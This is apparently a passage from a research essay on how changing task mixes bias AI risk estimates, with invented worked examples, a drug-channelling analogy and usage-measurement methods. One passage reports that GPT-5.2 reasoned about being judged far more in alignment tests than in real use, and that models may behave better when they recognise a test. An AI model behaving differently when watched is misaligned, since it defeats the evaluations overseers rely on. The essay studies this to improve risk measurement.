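Many of the tasks in the OpenAI study were also mundane. Calculating financial data, for example, was among the three most common finance tasks in every group outside finance, and a salesperson may have been doing it in a spreadsheet for years. Chin and Richmond found that people's work crosses occupational boundaries, but because they had only a single snapshot, they could not tell whether it does so more than before. They also could not observe what people would have done without ChatGPT, whether anyone used the output or whether a specialist reviewed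 it.

Google's data have a similar limitation, although they cover more of everyday life. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) examined about 14.7 million interactions with Google's AI products between 6 and 19 April 2026. For use outside work, it compared each subject's share of conversations with the share of time Americans spend on it. Government services and civic obligations had a share of conversations almost twenty times their share of time. Legal matters, finance and education were also well over-represented.

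People therefore seem to ask assistants many questions where bad advice could make them lose a benefit payment or a court case. Nearly half of the conversations about medical, legal, financial and government matters took place outside normal office hours, when it is harder to check an answer with a professional. These conversations carry some of the same risks of harm as the personal conversations that OpenAI overlooked before the GPT-4o update.

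But a factor of twenty can describe a small part of total use. If people spend 0.05% of their time on government services, conversations about them would make up only 1% of the total. People also turn to an assistant when something is confusing, so a subject full of forms and rules can easily take up a larger share of conversations than of people's time. The two weeks that Google sampled included the American tax deadline, which may have inflated the figure. Most importantly, one measurement can't show whether people are bringing more of these questions than they used to. That would require a second measurement, from a different season and with the same categories, and it would still leave out agentic coding, which Google did not include.

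### Difficulty, supervision and hazard

There is fairly strong evidence that people now give coding agents more difficult tasks. The estimated value of tasks rose within each of the main kinds of work, so a shift from one kind to another can't explain the increase. A change in who uses the agents still could, since few people appear in the sample more than once or twice. In chat, the average task became slightly simpler. Long-standing users bring more demanding tasks than newer users, but this could be because people attempt harder tasks over time, because those with simpler tasks are more likely to leave, or both.

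The best-supported change in supervision is that Claude Code users increasingly let commands run without approving each one, first by changing their own settings and then because Anthropic changed the default. It is much less certain that overall supervision has weakened, because experienced users interrupt more, users still reject many plans, and an automated check now covers many of the commands that people used to approve without much thought.

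These records contain no comparable series for hazard. The growth in operating software and in automated trading is consistent with riskier use, but both categories include plenty of harmless work. The low share of irreversible actions in February is reassuring only about that period. Newer publications have not provided a hazard series. As of mid-November, Anthropic had last updated the Economic Index on 26 June. Its *Working with AI* (2026), published in late November, draws on interviews at 58 companies instead of usage records.

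Anthropic could fill much of this gap by scoring a new sample of tool calls as it did in February. In a sample of a million calls, even a rise from 0.8% to 0.9% would increase the number of irreversible actions from about 8,000 to about 9,000. That increase would probably be larger than chance would produce, although calls from the same customer tend to resemble each other. To find out whether the rise came from escalation, Anthropic would also have to report the figure separately for customers who were already present in February.

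## How far the shift biases a risk estimate

No company has published the harm rates and task shares needed to measure how much the shift in tasks biased a real pre-launch risk estimate. A hypothetical example can still show how large the error could be and which changes would cause most of it.

### A worked example with invented numbers

In this hypothetical example, the developer of a coding agent sorts tasks into three kinds. It tests the agent on the mix it expects, but users bring a different mix. The numbers in the table are invented.

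| Kind of task | Harm rate per 100,000 | Share in the tests | Share in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible work | 1 | 80% | 70% |
| Changes to shared code | 10 | 18% | 22% |
| Operating live systems | 200 | 2% | 8% |

The developer multiplies each harm rate by its share in the tests and adds up the results. This gives an estimate of

0.80 × 1 + 0.18 × 10 + 0.02 × 200 = 6.6

seriously harmful tasks per 100,000. With the real mix, the figure is

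0.70 × 1 + 0.22 × 10 + 0.08 × 200 = 18.9

The average harm almost triples, although the agent is no worse at any kind of task and only one task in ten has moved from one kind to another. This increase is slightly more than 2.5-fold, the upper limit on the effect of changing conversations from OpenAI's error split.

Live-system tasks may also become harder, for example if users who once let the agent restart a test server now let it change a payment system. If this raises the harm rate for these tasks from 200 to 300, the total becomes 0.7 + 2.2 + 24.0 = 26.9, about four times the estimate. If use also grows from 1 million to 2 million tasks a day, the expected number of seriously harmful tasks rises from 66 to 538 a day. The doubling in traffic, which the developer will easily notice, explains only a factor of two in this eightfold increase.

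The error per task has two parts. Let p and h be the shares and harm rates that the developer assumed, and p′ and h′ the real ones. Then

Σ p′h′ − Σ ph = Σ (p′ − p)h + Σ p′(h′ − h)

The first sum on the right is the effect of the changed mix at the old harm rates, and the second is the effect of the changed harm rates at the new mix. In the example they are 12.3 and 8.0, which add up to 20.3, the difference between 26.9 and 6.6.

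The second part is large only because the first change also happened. If live-system tasks had become harder but stayed at 2% of the total, the error would have been 0.02 × 100 = 2.0. The other 6.0 arises because the two changes multiply each other. A developer that studied the changes separately would expect an error of 14.3, almost a third less than the actual error.

The mix makes an estimate too low when the kinds of task that gain share are, on the whole, the more harmful ones. To state this exactly, let w be a kind's real share divided by its share in the tests. The first sum then equals the covariance of w and h, weighted by the test mix:

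Σ (p′ − p)h = Cov(w, h)

Here w is 0.875 for reversible work, 1.22 for shared code and 4 for live systems, so it rises with the harm rate and the covariance is positive. If users had avoided the most hazardous work, the covariance would have been negative and the estimate too high. The formula fails for any kind of task missing from the tests, because calculating w would mean dividing by zero.

A small shift towards the most hazardous kind of work can add more risk than a large shift towards other kinds. Each percentage point of tasks that moves from reversible work to live systems adds about 2 harmful tasks per 100,000, while a point that moves to shared code adds only 0.09. Even a 20-point move to shared code would therefore add fewer harmful tasks than a one-point move to live systems. The most visible changes in usage records may be the least important for risk. In Claude Code, the share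 of sessions spent writing documents and analysing data roughly doubled to a fifth, but a rise from 1% to 2% in some dangerous kind of work, too small to appear in most summaries, could have increased risk more.

### Which way each test errs

The same developer could have made the opposite mistake. If it had built its tests mainly from hazardous tasks, with 20% reversible work, 30% shared code and 50% live systems, the average would have been

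0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 10 + 0.50 × 200 = 103.2

This estimate is over five times the real figure of 18.9, even though every harm rate is correct. Whether a test usually overestimates or underestimates the risk therefore depends on how the developer chose the tasks, but other faults can reverse the direction of the error.

| Test | Usual error, if read as a forecast of harm | When it errs the other way |
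|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark of ordinary tasks | Too low if users bring more hazardous work than the benchmark contains | Too high if most real requests are simpler and safer |
| Difficult or adversarial prompts | Too high, because dangerous requests are rarer in real use | Too low if the model recognises the test and behaves better |
| Expert probing for a ceiling | Too high, because few users push as hard as experts | Too low if the experts miss an ability that users later find |
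| Trial with staff or a few users | Too low if customers are less skilled or less careful | Too high if the participants take on riskier work than customers do |
| Replay of past conversations | Too low if the new model attracts more hazardous tasks | Too high if it mainly attracts simple ones |
| Simulated work with mock tools | Too low, because the agent cannot damage anything | Too high if the simulated tasks are unusually hazardous and testers count attempted damage |

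Mock tools cause an error in risk estimates that a better task mix cannot correct. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a system for testing customer service agents before they deal with real customers. It runs 100 simulated sessions in under ten minutes, and it caught failed tool calls and a faulty server set-up. But the system used mock versions of any tools that could change something, and these returned made-up responses, so the tests could not show what the agent's actions would have done to real systems. The paper therefore treats simulation as a first screen before live evaluation.

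If the hypothetical developer had used mock tools and counted only actual damage, it would have found no harm from live-system tasks, and its estimate would have been 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.6. Using the real mix of tasks would have raised the estimate only to 2.9, because the most dangerous tasks would still have counted as harmless. The developer could improve the estimate by also counting every destructive command the agent tried to run. Even then, a test of 100 live-system tasks with a harm rate of 200 per 100,000 would have only an 18% chance of including at least one failure.

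Adversarial tests can overestimate risk because they contain too many dangerous requests, and underestimate it because models may behave better when they recognise the test. These errors can partly cancel. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 reasoned about the oversight process, for example about how someone would judge its answer, in 62% and 76% of samples from two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. A monitor also flagged this reasoning as affecting the model's decisions more often in those tests than in replayed conversations.

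If a model recognised the test and caused harm only a tenth as often as in real use, the invented developer's hazardous test set would give an estimate of 10.3 instead of 103.2. The real figure is 18.9, so the estimate would fall from more than five times the real figure to little more than half of it. The developer could not tell from the score alone which of the two errors was larger.

A developer can adjust for the excess of dangerous prompts in an adversarial test by comparing earlier test scores with the rates observed after launch. Williams and colleagues did this for OpenAI's Challenging Prompts by fitting a line to the logarithms of past scores and actual rates. In the invented example, a developer that had seen 103.2 in the tests and 18.9 in use would divide its test score by about 5.5. But if work on live systems then grew from 8% to 16% of tasks, replacing reversible work, the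 actual figure would rise to 34.8, while the adjusted test score would still be 18.9. The adjusted test, like a replay of past conversations, therefore depends on a stable task mix.

Staff trials are the hardest to classify, because an AI company's engineers may catch more mistakes than customers would but may also give agents more ambitious work. Whether a trial overstates or understates the risk depends on which difference affects the risk more for that product.

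### Whether harder tasks fail more often

The example's rise from 200 to 300 assumes that live-system tasks cause more harm as they get harder. There are public figures on how failure changes with difficulty, but none on how harm does. For the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic sampled a million chat conversations and a million API records from one week in November 2025. It had Claude estimate how long each task would take a person and judge whether the attempt succeeded.

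The API success rate was around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour and roughly 45% for those that would take five hours or more. The failure rate was therefore about 1.4 times as high for the long tasks (55% versus 40%). If harm rose in the same proportion, a shift from short tasks to long ones would raise the harm rate for live systems from 200 to 275, close to the 300 in the example.

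Difficulty made less difference in chat. Tasks whose prompts required less than a high school education to understand succeeded 70% of the time, and college-level tasks succeeded 66% of the time. On the same assumption, that would raise the harm rate only from 200 to about 227. Chat users succeeded more often overall, in 67% of conversations compared with 49% of API records. Their tasks would nevertheless have taken a person longer on average, at 3.1 hours compared with 1.7.

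Anthropic suggests that chat users do better on long tasks because they can break them into steps and correct mistakes along the way. If so, harder tasks are most likely to raise the harm rate where supervision is weakest. However, the comparison with API use is uneven because each API record contained only one prompt and one reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. Claude may have marked some of that work as unsuccessful because it was unfinished.

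Users also choose which tasks to bring, and if they avoid those they expect the assistant to fail at, its recorded failure rate will be lower than it would be across everything they might have asked. Suppose people need to do 100 five-hour tasks and give the assistant the 50 that look most promising. It fails at 55% of these and would have failed at 85% of the rest. If growing trust leads people to hand over all 100, the failure rate rises to 70%, even though the model hasn't changed. A developer that took its harm rates from earlier use would then underestimate the new ones.

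Relatedly, Anthropic says that better models' success rates might not appear to improve, because users may respond by bringing harder versions of the same kind of task. If so, h would fall less than tests on a fixed set of tasks suggest.

However, users who attempt harder tasks do not necessarily fail more often. In Anthropic's March data, experienced chat users brought harder tasks than newcomers and still succeeded more often, although people who often failed may have stopped using the assistant.

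The number of tasks can also change when each one gets longer. If a user combines five one-hour tasks into one five-hour task, the failure rate per task rises from 0.40 to 0.55, but the expected number of failures for the same work falls from 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 to 0.55. Whether harm also falls depends on how much damage a failure does when it affects five hours of work.

Lower success on hard tasks reduces the risk from misuse. If the API figures applied to malicious requests, attackers' success rate would fall from 60% on the shortest tasks to 45% on the longest, a drop of a quarter. A developer that assumed harder requests were always more dangerous could therefore overestimate how often misuse succeeds while underestimating accidents.

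### Channelling in medicine

Drug researchers have dealt with a similar problem, called channelling, for decades. *Channeling bias in the interpretation of drug effects* (Petri and Urquhart, 1991) describes how a new drug's claimed advantages can lead doctors to prescribe it to patients who already have particular health problems. Those patients often do worse whichever drug they take, so the new drug looks more dangerous than it is.

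Anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can cause bleeding in the stomach and gut, are a well-documented case. In the 1990s, doctors began prescribing newer ones, including meloxicam and a group called coxibs, that seemed less likely to cause it. Trials suggested that meloxicam was gentler than most older drugs, but Britain's system for reporting side effects received many reports of gut complications in people taking it.

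In *Channelling bias and the incidence of gastrointestinal haemorrhage in users of meloxicam*, MacDonald, Morant and colleagues used British general practice records from 1987 to 2001. Most risk factors for bleeding were more common among patients who received the newer drugs, meloxicam and coxibs. After adjusting for these factors, they estimated that the risk of hospital admission for bleeding was 0.84 times as high on meloxicam as on the older drugs (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.17) and 0.36 times as high on coxibs (0.14 to 0.97). Only the coxibs were clearly safer, because their interval lies entirely below 1.

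Pfizer, which sold one of the coxibs, paid one of the authors to carry out the analysis. But Moore, Derry and colleagues (2006), in *Nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), cyxlooxygenase-2 selective inhibitors (coxibs) and gastrointestinal harm*, found a similar benefit in randomised trials. In three large trials with 34,460 patients, coxibs roughly halved the rate of serious stomach and gut problems. Three large studies of ordinary practice also found about half the risk with coxibs after adjusting for channelling.

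A new drug can halve every patient's risk and still look worse than the old one. Suppose the old drug causes bleeding in 2 of every 1,000 low-risk patients and 20 of every 1,000 high-risk patients, and the new drug halves those rates to 1 and 10. If 10% of the old drug's patients are high-risk, its overall rate is 3.8 per 1,000. If half of the new drug's patients are high-risk, its overall rate is 5.5 per 1,000, about 45% higher. Likewise, a new assistant could be safer than its predecessor on every kind of task and still cause more accidents per task if people trust it with more dangerous work.

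Doctors don't always give new drugs to sicker patients. *Prescription channeling of COX-2 inhibitors and traditional nonselective nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Moride, Ducruet and colleagues, 2005) examined prescriptions in Quebec in 2000, soon after the province's drug plan began paying for coxibs. Compared with patients under 55, those aged 75 or over had 4.2 times the odds of receiving a coxib instead of an older drug. But a study of older Americans had found that doctors gave coxibs to many people with no risk factors and failed to give them to people who had some. Catalog of Bias' *Channelling bias* adds that doctors may prefer to try a less established drug on younger or healthier patients. That preference resembles the view that people do hazardous work themselves instead of bringing it to an assistant, and it would bias a comparison in the opposite direction from giving new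 drugs to sicker patients.

Researchers can also blame channelling for a harm that the drug really causes. Channelling was a plausible explanation for deaths among people taking salmeterol, because doctors often gave this asthma drug to patients with severe asthma. But *Long-acting beta-agonists plus inhaled corticosteroids safety* reports that researchers stopped a randomised trial in 2003 because, in an early analysis, mortality was four times as high with salmeterol as with a placebo. A developer that sees more accidents after launch should also be careful about blaming them all on riskier tasks.

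A correct prediction about one harm does not rule out another harm. *Do coxibs reduce prescription of gastroprotective agents?* reports that the coxib rofecoxib left the market worldwide in September 2004 because of evidence that it increased cardiovascular risk. Similarly, a developer could correctly predict fewer deleted databases but miss a rise in leaked passwords.

Drug researchers adjust for channelling because they want to know whether a drug is dangerous for a given patient. A developer needs the same adjustment to find out whether a new model is safer than the old one at a given task. But a forecast of how much harm will follow a launch has to include the effect of users bringing more dangerous tasks, because those tasks can cause accidents. Medicine also differs in that the patients in these studies were already ill, whereas an assistant can create tasks that nobody would have attempted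 without it.

### What a developer would have to measure

To learn whether its estimate was too high or too low, a developer would first need the real share of the most hazardous tasks. In the invented example, let s be the change in the share of shared-code tasks and l the change for live systems, both in percentage points. The shift in mix makes the estimate too low whenever

9 × s + 199 × l > 0

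The numbers 9 and 199 are the differences between those kinds' harm rates and the rate for reversible work. The direction therefore depends almost entirely on l, unless the share of shared-code tasks moves the opposite way by more than 22 times as much. The developer can work this out from the relative sizes of the harm rates alone, which are easier to estimate than the rates themselves.

It would also need the harm rate under the supervision that users provide, because better checks can reduce harm by more than a riskier mix of tasks increases it. With the real mix, the original estimate of 6.6 would be correct if the harm rate for live systems fell from 200 to about 46. Any larger fall would make the estimate too high, even though live-system tasks had become four times as common. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of dangerous commands in its experiment with paid testers. If a similar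 check prevented 89% of the harm from live-system tasks, and the developer had not allowed for it before launch, the real figure would be about 4.7.

Rates of serious harm are hard to measure because such harm is rare. If a developer tested 1,000 live-system tasks and found two serious failures, its best estimate would be 200 per 100,000, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 24 to 720. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 200 from one of 300 at the usual 5% significance level, it would need around 39,000 independent tasks in each group. Less serious failures are more common and could reveal a change sooner, if they rise and fall with the serious ones.

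Finally, the developer would have to find out how many tasks fit none of its categories. If 1% of real tasks were of a kind it had never considered, and these caused serious harm at a rate of 2,000 per 100,000, they would add 20 harmful tasks per 100,000 overall. That is about as large as the whole error of 20.3 in the example, and the developer would miss it if it looked only at its original three categories.

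## Can usage records correct the estimate in time?

A developer can use usage records to find the actual share of each kind of task and correct its pre-launch estimate. But the records don't exist until people use the model, and the developer may have released another model by the time an analyst has counted the tasks. The correction helps only if it comes soon enough to limit harm from the current model or if it improves the forecast for the next one.

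### How Clio turns conversations into shares

Anthropic has too many conversations for people to read, and users discuss private matters in them, so it built Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, which uses language models to read conversations instead. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *Clio*. A model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wants done, while leaving out private details. Software then converts each answer into a list of numbers, with similar answers getting similar numbers, and uses these to group the answers. Another model reads some of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short summary for the group.

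Before an analyst sees anything, the system discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts, and a final model removes any summary that still contains private information. The remaining groups form a hierarchy, so the analyst can move from a broad subject such as writing to a narrow one such as dark comedy. If a question has fixed answers, the system counts the answers.

Analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49, and in a test on nearly 20,000 synthetic conversations it recovered the right topic categories 94% of the time. However, the test did not cover judgements about how a model behaves. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that group summaries tend to assume the worst, so they may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". It recommends using fixed categories to measure how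 common something is and free-form groups to understand what each category contains.

The minimum group size protects users but can hide rare hazardous uses. If the minimum is 50 conversations and the sample contains 250,000, a use that makes up less than 0.02% of the sample either disappears or ends up in a broader group. Suppose one task in 10,000 is of a dangerous kind that causes serious harm one time in ten. That kind of task would account for only about 25 conversations but would add 1 seriously harmful task per 100,000. In the three-task example, reversible work adds only 0.7 per 100,000, although it makes up 70% of real use.

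This limit applies mainly to research and publication. When Anthropic uses Clio to investigate abuse, it drops the minimum sizes and lets a few authorised employees trace results to individual accounts. A developer may therefore know much more about hazardous use than it publishes. Even then, Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

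### What usage records miss

An AI developer may see much of the riskiest work only in pieces. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code but has said that it has no reliable way to join separate API requests into sessions. For example, one request might export a list of customers and the next might upload a file to a public website. Each request looks routine on its own, but together they amount to a leak. In October, Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced traces, linked records of an agent's steps, for software built on its models. Customers could use traces to classify whole sessions and share the totals, but this would help a usage study only if enough customers did so.

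Other work never enters the analysis. Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of their published results, although some of Anthropic's later studies include API customers. Anthropic's safety investigations with Clio leave out some organisations whose agreements prevent it from retaining their data. These exclusions bias the task mix if the hidden work differs from the visible work. For example, if 60% of tasks are visible and 4% of those touch live systems, while 14% of the hidden tasks do, the true share is

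0.60 × 4% + 0.40 × 14% = 8%

The records would show half of that. Analysing more of the visible conversations would only make the wrong figure more precise.

A developer has no usage records from people who run an openly released model on their own machines. It also can't see how people use abilities that another company has copied from its model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns in which companies use networks of fraudulent accounts to collect a model's outputs and train their own models on them. According to Anthropic, such companies have released models without comparable safeguards. Anthropic estimates that new defences have cut the amount of data they collect by 90% to 99%. Until a developer removes the fraudulent accounts, their requests can also distort its record of which tasks users bring, because the companies send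 them to collect training data.

Usage records rarely show what happened after a conversation. If an assistant writes a persuasive email for a fraudster, the harm occurs when somebody pays, perhaps weeks later and on another company's system. A wrong dose or a faulty contract may also cause harm long after the session ends. Usage records therefore measure p, the task mix, much better than h, the harm rate.

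One provider's users are also a poor sample of everyone who uses AI. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) found that computing and mathematical occupations accounted for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of business conversations, but only 3.4% of American jobs. Their estimate of AI's effect on employment changed sign when they switched from Anthropic's consumer data to its business data. A developer can use its own customers' task mix to correct an estimate for its own product, but a regulator estimating the risk from AI as a whole can't rely on that mix, and neither can a developer entering a new market.

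### Correcting for classifier errors

A classifier, usually a language model, has to assign each task to a kind, and its mistakes distort the shares. Suppose that a classifier looks for live-system tasks. Its sensitivity is the proportion of those tasks that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the proportion of other tasks that it flags by mistake. If the true share is p, then

flagged share = sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)

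The table shows the result for a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%.

| True share | Flagged share | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 9.0% | 80% |
| 0.2% | 2.2% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 4% |

The error is small for a common kind of task. But if a kind of task makes up only 0.1% of use, the flagged share is more than twenty times the true share. The error also makes changes hard to see, because if the true share doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the flagged share rises only from 2.09% to 2.18%.

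If the developer knows both error rates, it can solve the equation for the true share:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the first row of the table, the formula gives (9.04% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%) = 8%. It is much less accurate for rare tasks, because small mistakes in the error rates matter more. Suppose the true share is 0.1% and a developer assumes a false-positive rate of 2%. If the rate is really 2.1%, the developer will estimate a share of 0.21%. If it is really 1.9%, the estimate will be negative. To measure a false-positive rate of 2% to within 0.02 percentage points, people would have to check almost 2 million harmless tasks.

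Checking a sample of the flagged tasks takes less work. If 2.09% of all tasks are flagged and 4.3% of those flags are correct, then correctly flagged tasks make up 0.09% of all tasks. Dividing by the sensitivity of 90% gives an estimate that 0.1% of all tasks are hazardous. The developer no longer needs to know the false-positive rate, but somebody has to read the sampled conversations, which conflicts with the aim of keeping them private. The developer also still needs to know the sensitivity, which means finding out how many hazardous tasks the classifier missed.

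A classifier's error rates depend on what people ask, so rates measured before launch may not hold afterwards. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with a separate model's ratings. The classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing uncensored sexual and violent novels, but 31% in a group about unconstrained roleplay on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. A classifier might wrongly flag a fifth of résumé requests. If these grew from 5% to 10% of use during a busy season for job applications, its false-positive rate would rise by about a percentage point, which could be mistaken for a rise in dangerous requests.

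Some of the risky requests that matter make up far less than 0.1% of conversations. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.002% contained requests that broke its election rules. If that percentage applies to the whole sample, it represents about five conversations. Chance could easily have made it two or eleven, and a classifier that wrongly flagged one in 50,000 harmless conversations would have produced about five flags even if there were no real violations. The figure is good evidence that such requests were rare that week, but we would need a much larger sample to tell whether they later doubled.

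### Reweighting the estimate

Once a developer has the corrected shares, reweighting takes a few seconds. In the three-task example, it raises the estimate from 6.6 to 18.9.

Reweighting also lets a developer make forecasts from a deliberately hazardous set of tests. The developer's average was 103.2 when half of its test tasks involved live systems, but reweighting those results by the same real shares also gives 18.9. A developer can therefore include as many dangerous tasks as it likes, as long as it keeps separate results for each kind of task.

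The true figure in the example was 26.9 because users brought harder live-system tasks, which raised the harm rate for that kind from 200 to 300. Reweighting misses this increase because it relies on the tasks within each kind staying the same. The developer could reduce the problem by dividing live-system tasks more finely. For example, they might consist of the two kinds below, with invented numbers that match the earlier totals.

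| Kind of live-system task | Harm rate per 100,000 | Share of all tasks in the tests | Share of all tasks in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting servers | 100 | 1.5% | 4% |
| Changing payment systems | 500 | 0.5% | 4% |

The average harm rate for live-system tasks is 200 with the test shares and 300 with the real ones. Reversible work and shared code still add 0.7 and 2.2, so reweighting with four kinds of task instead of three gives

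0.7 + 2.2 + 0.04 × 100 + 0.04 × 500 = 26.9

But each narrower kind of task needs its own tests. If only 250 of 1,000 live-system tests involved payments, the developer could expect one or two serious failures among them, which is too few to estimate a rate. And if the harm rate rose because users had stopped checking the agent's work, the developer would have to divide tasks not only by subject but also by supervision, for example by whether a person approved each command, and test the agent under each arrangement.

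Yin and Ogut faced the same limit in their employment data. They reweighted Claude's records so that each occupation counted in proportion to its share of American jobs, which reduced the estimated effect on employment by 93%. But accountants who use Claude may do different work from those who don't, and Yin and Ogut could not correct for such differences within an occupation because there are no representative data on how much time all its workers spend on each task.

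Reweighting also cannot cover a kind of task that the developer never tested. If 1% of real tasks fit no category, the developer could assume that they cause harm at the same rate as its worst tested kind, 200 per 100,000, and add 2 per 100,000 to the estimate. In the example where such tasks caused harm at a rate of 2,000 per 100,000, they added 20 per 100,000, so this correction would cover only a tenth of the added harm.

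Free-form grouping is more useful here because it can reveal a use that nobody thought to include in a list. Clio once found requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the grouping led investigators to a coordinated operation. A developer who finds a new use still has to write tests for it before the estimate can include it.

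### Projecting the next task mix

Reweighting corrects the estimate for a model that people already have. For the next model, the developer has to forecast the shares, and differences between new and experienced users offer one way to do so. The March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index was the first to analyse systematically how use varies with time since signing up, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. If each experience group keeps its current habits, then

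next share of kind k = Σₐ (group a's share of all tasks) × (share of kind k among group a's tasks)

Suppose live-system tasks make up 4% of what users bring in their first month, 8% in the next five months and 16% after that. If users in these three periods contribute 50%, 25% and 25% of all tasks, the overall share of live-system tasks is 8%. If growth then slows and the contributions become 30%, 30% and 40%, the share will rise to 10%. At the tested harm rates, with the share of reversible work falling by the same amount, this would raise the estimate from 18.9 to 22.9. If a marketing campaign instead increased the newest users' contribution to 70% and left 15% for each of the other groups, the share of live-system tasks would fall to 6.4%.

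The projection assumes that today's newcomers will come to behave like today's veterans. They may not, since many will leave and early adopters may have been unusual from the start. Following the same accounts for several months would show how people change. Anthropic can do this with Claude Code, but outside researchers have not been able to, because each study in Anthropic's access programme draws a new random sample. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider its privacy assessment before supporting research that follows users over time.

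A projection from experience also leaves out any sudden change that a new model causes. The developer could estimate that change from earlier launches by comparing what existing users did in the weeks before and after each one. If the share of live-system tasks rose by about a tenth after each of the last four launches, the developer could sensibly add a tenth to the next forecast. This adjustment would still fail if the new model could do a kind of work that earlier models could not.

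Published usage data often arrive too late to correct the estimate. The March report covered conversations from 5 to 12 February and appeared on 24 March, almost six weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only about a month after GPT-5.1, so with a similar delay, GPT-5.1's task mix would have been published after its successor was released. A developer's own staff can see their figures much sooner.

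### Sampling hazardous cases more heavily

To estimate harm rates from real use, reviewers have to examine individual sessions, and a random sample will contain very little serious harm. At a rate of 18.9 seriously harmful tasks per 100,000, they would expect to find about two in a random sample of 10,000 tasks.

Stratified sampling divides the tasks into groups, called strata, and examines a larger share of the groups likely to contain harm. Suppose an automated check flags 2% of tasks, and serious harm occurs in 800 of every 100,000 flagged tasks and in 3 of every 100,000 others. The overall rate is then 0.02 × 800 + 0.98 × 3 ≈ 18.9 per 100,000. If reviewers examine 5,000 tasks from each group, they can expect to find about 40 harmful tasks in the flagged group and will probably find none in the other.

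The raw result, 40 in 10,000, is about 21 times the true rate, because half of the sample came from a group that makes up only 2% of use. The developer therefore has to weight each group back to its real size:

estimated harm rate = Σₛ (stratum s's share of all tasks) × (harmful tasks found in s ÷ tasks examined in s)

With 40 harmful tasks in the flagged sample and none in the other, the estimate is 0.02 × 40/5,000, or 16 per 100,000. On average, this design is about as precise as a random sample of 30,000 but requires a third of the review work.

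Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the tasks that the check did not flag. Even if a review of 5,000 of them finds no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 60 per 100,000, more than three times the overall figure in the example. A developer that examined only flagged tasks would miss this harm, so it has to keep reviewing some unflagged ones, even though nearly all of them will be harmless.

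### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a small share of its users and checks what they do with it before releasing it more widely. This is the earliest way to observe which tasks the public brings to the new model. If users give the example's agent 2 million tasks a day, a random 1% of users will provide about 20,000, of which 1,600 will involve live systems. From one day of records, an analyst could estimate the 8% share to within about 0.4 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely after allowing for similar tasks from the same person.

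Harm takes longer to measure. At the true rate of 26.9 per 100,000, the 1% stage would produce about 38 seriously harmful tasks in a week, compared with the 9 implied by the original estimate of 6.6. If the developer learns of the harm, that difference is large enough to justify stopping the release. A full release would produce almost 3,800 such tasks in the same week.

It matters that users are chosen at random, because volunteers may be more adventurous than other customers. Limiting the first stage to staff or vetted organisations is safer, but it shows which tasks those users bring rather than which tasks the public would bring. Even with random selection, a one-week stage will miss habits that take hundreds of sessions to develop and attackers who arrive only after the model becomes famous. A staged release is also a poor way to look for catastrophes, because one would have to happen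 before it appeared in the records.

Anthropic has used Clio to monitor a launch for risks it had not foreseen. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer, then analysed a large sample of conversations in which the model did so. Staff used the results to refine safeguards and act against accounts that broke the rules. It is unclear how much harm this prevented, because Tamkin and colleagues do not give a figure or compare it with a launch without such monitoring.

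### Publishing and scoring forecasts

After a launch, almost any outcome can seem to fit what a developer vaguely expected. If it publishes its forecast beforehand, outsiders can see how far the task mix moved and whether its forecasts are improving. Williams and colleagues recommend putting both the predictions and the later checks in system cards. They scored their own forecasts with a standard rule that a developer could also apply to task shares. If the forecast share is q and K of N tasks turn out to be of that kind, then

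score = −[K × ln q + (N − K) × ln(1 − q)] ÷ N

A lower score is better, and a forecast that matches the actual share gets the lowest possible score. If 8% of tasks involve live systems, a forecast of 8% scores 0.279, a forecast of 10% scores 0.281 and a forecast of 2% scores 0.332. The developer should also score the simple forecast that nothing will change, and use a more complicated projection only if it scores lower.

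Publishing separate forecasts for the task mix and the harm rates would expose errors that a forecast of total harm can hide. A developer might expect 5% of tasks to involve live systems, with a harm rate of 400, when the actual figures are 10% and 200. The forecast of total harm from these tasks would be exactly right even though both parts were wrong, so the next forecast could fail badly.

### Duties to monitor and report

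Developers have to collect some of this information by law. In the European Union, the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the European Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

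A code of practice sets out how developers can comply with the Act, and its Commitment 8 covers who within a company manages the most serious risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The developer must describe this division in its safety framework and give the people responsible enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. But a developer could satisfy Commitment 8 without counting how many tasks of each kind users bring to its assistant.

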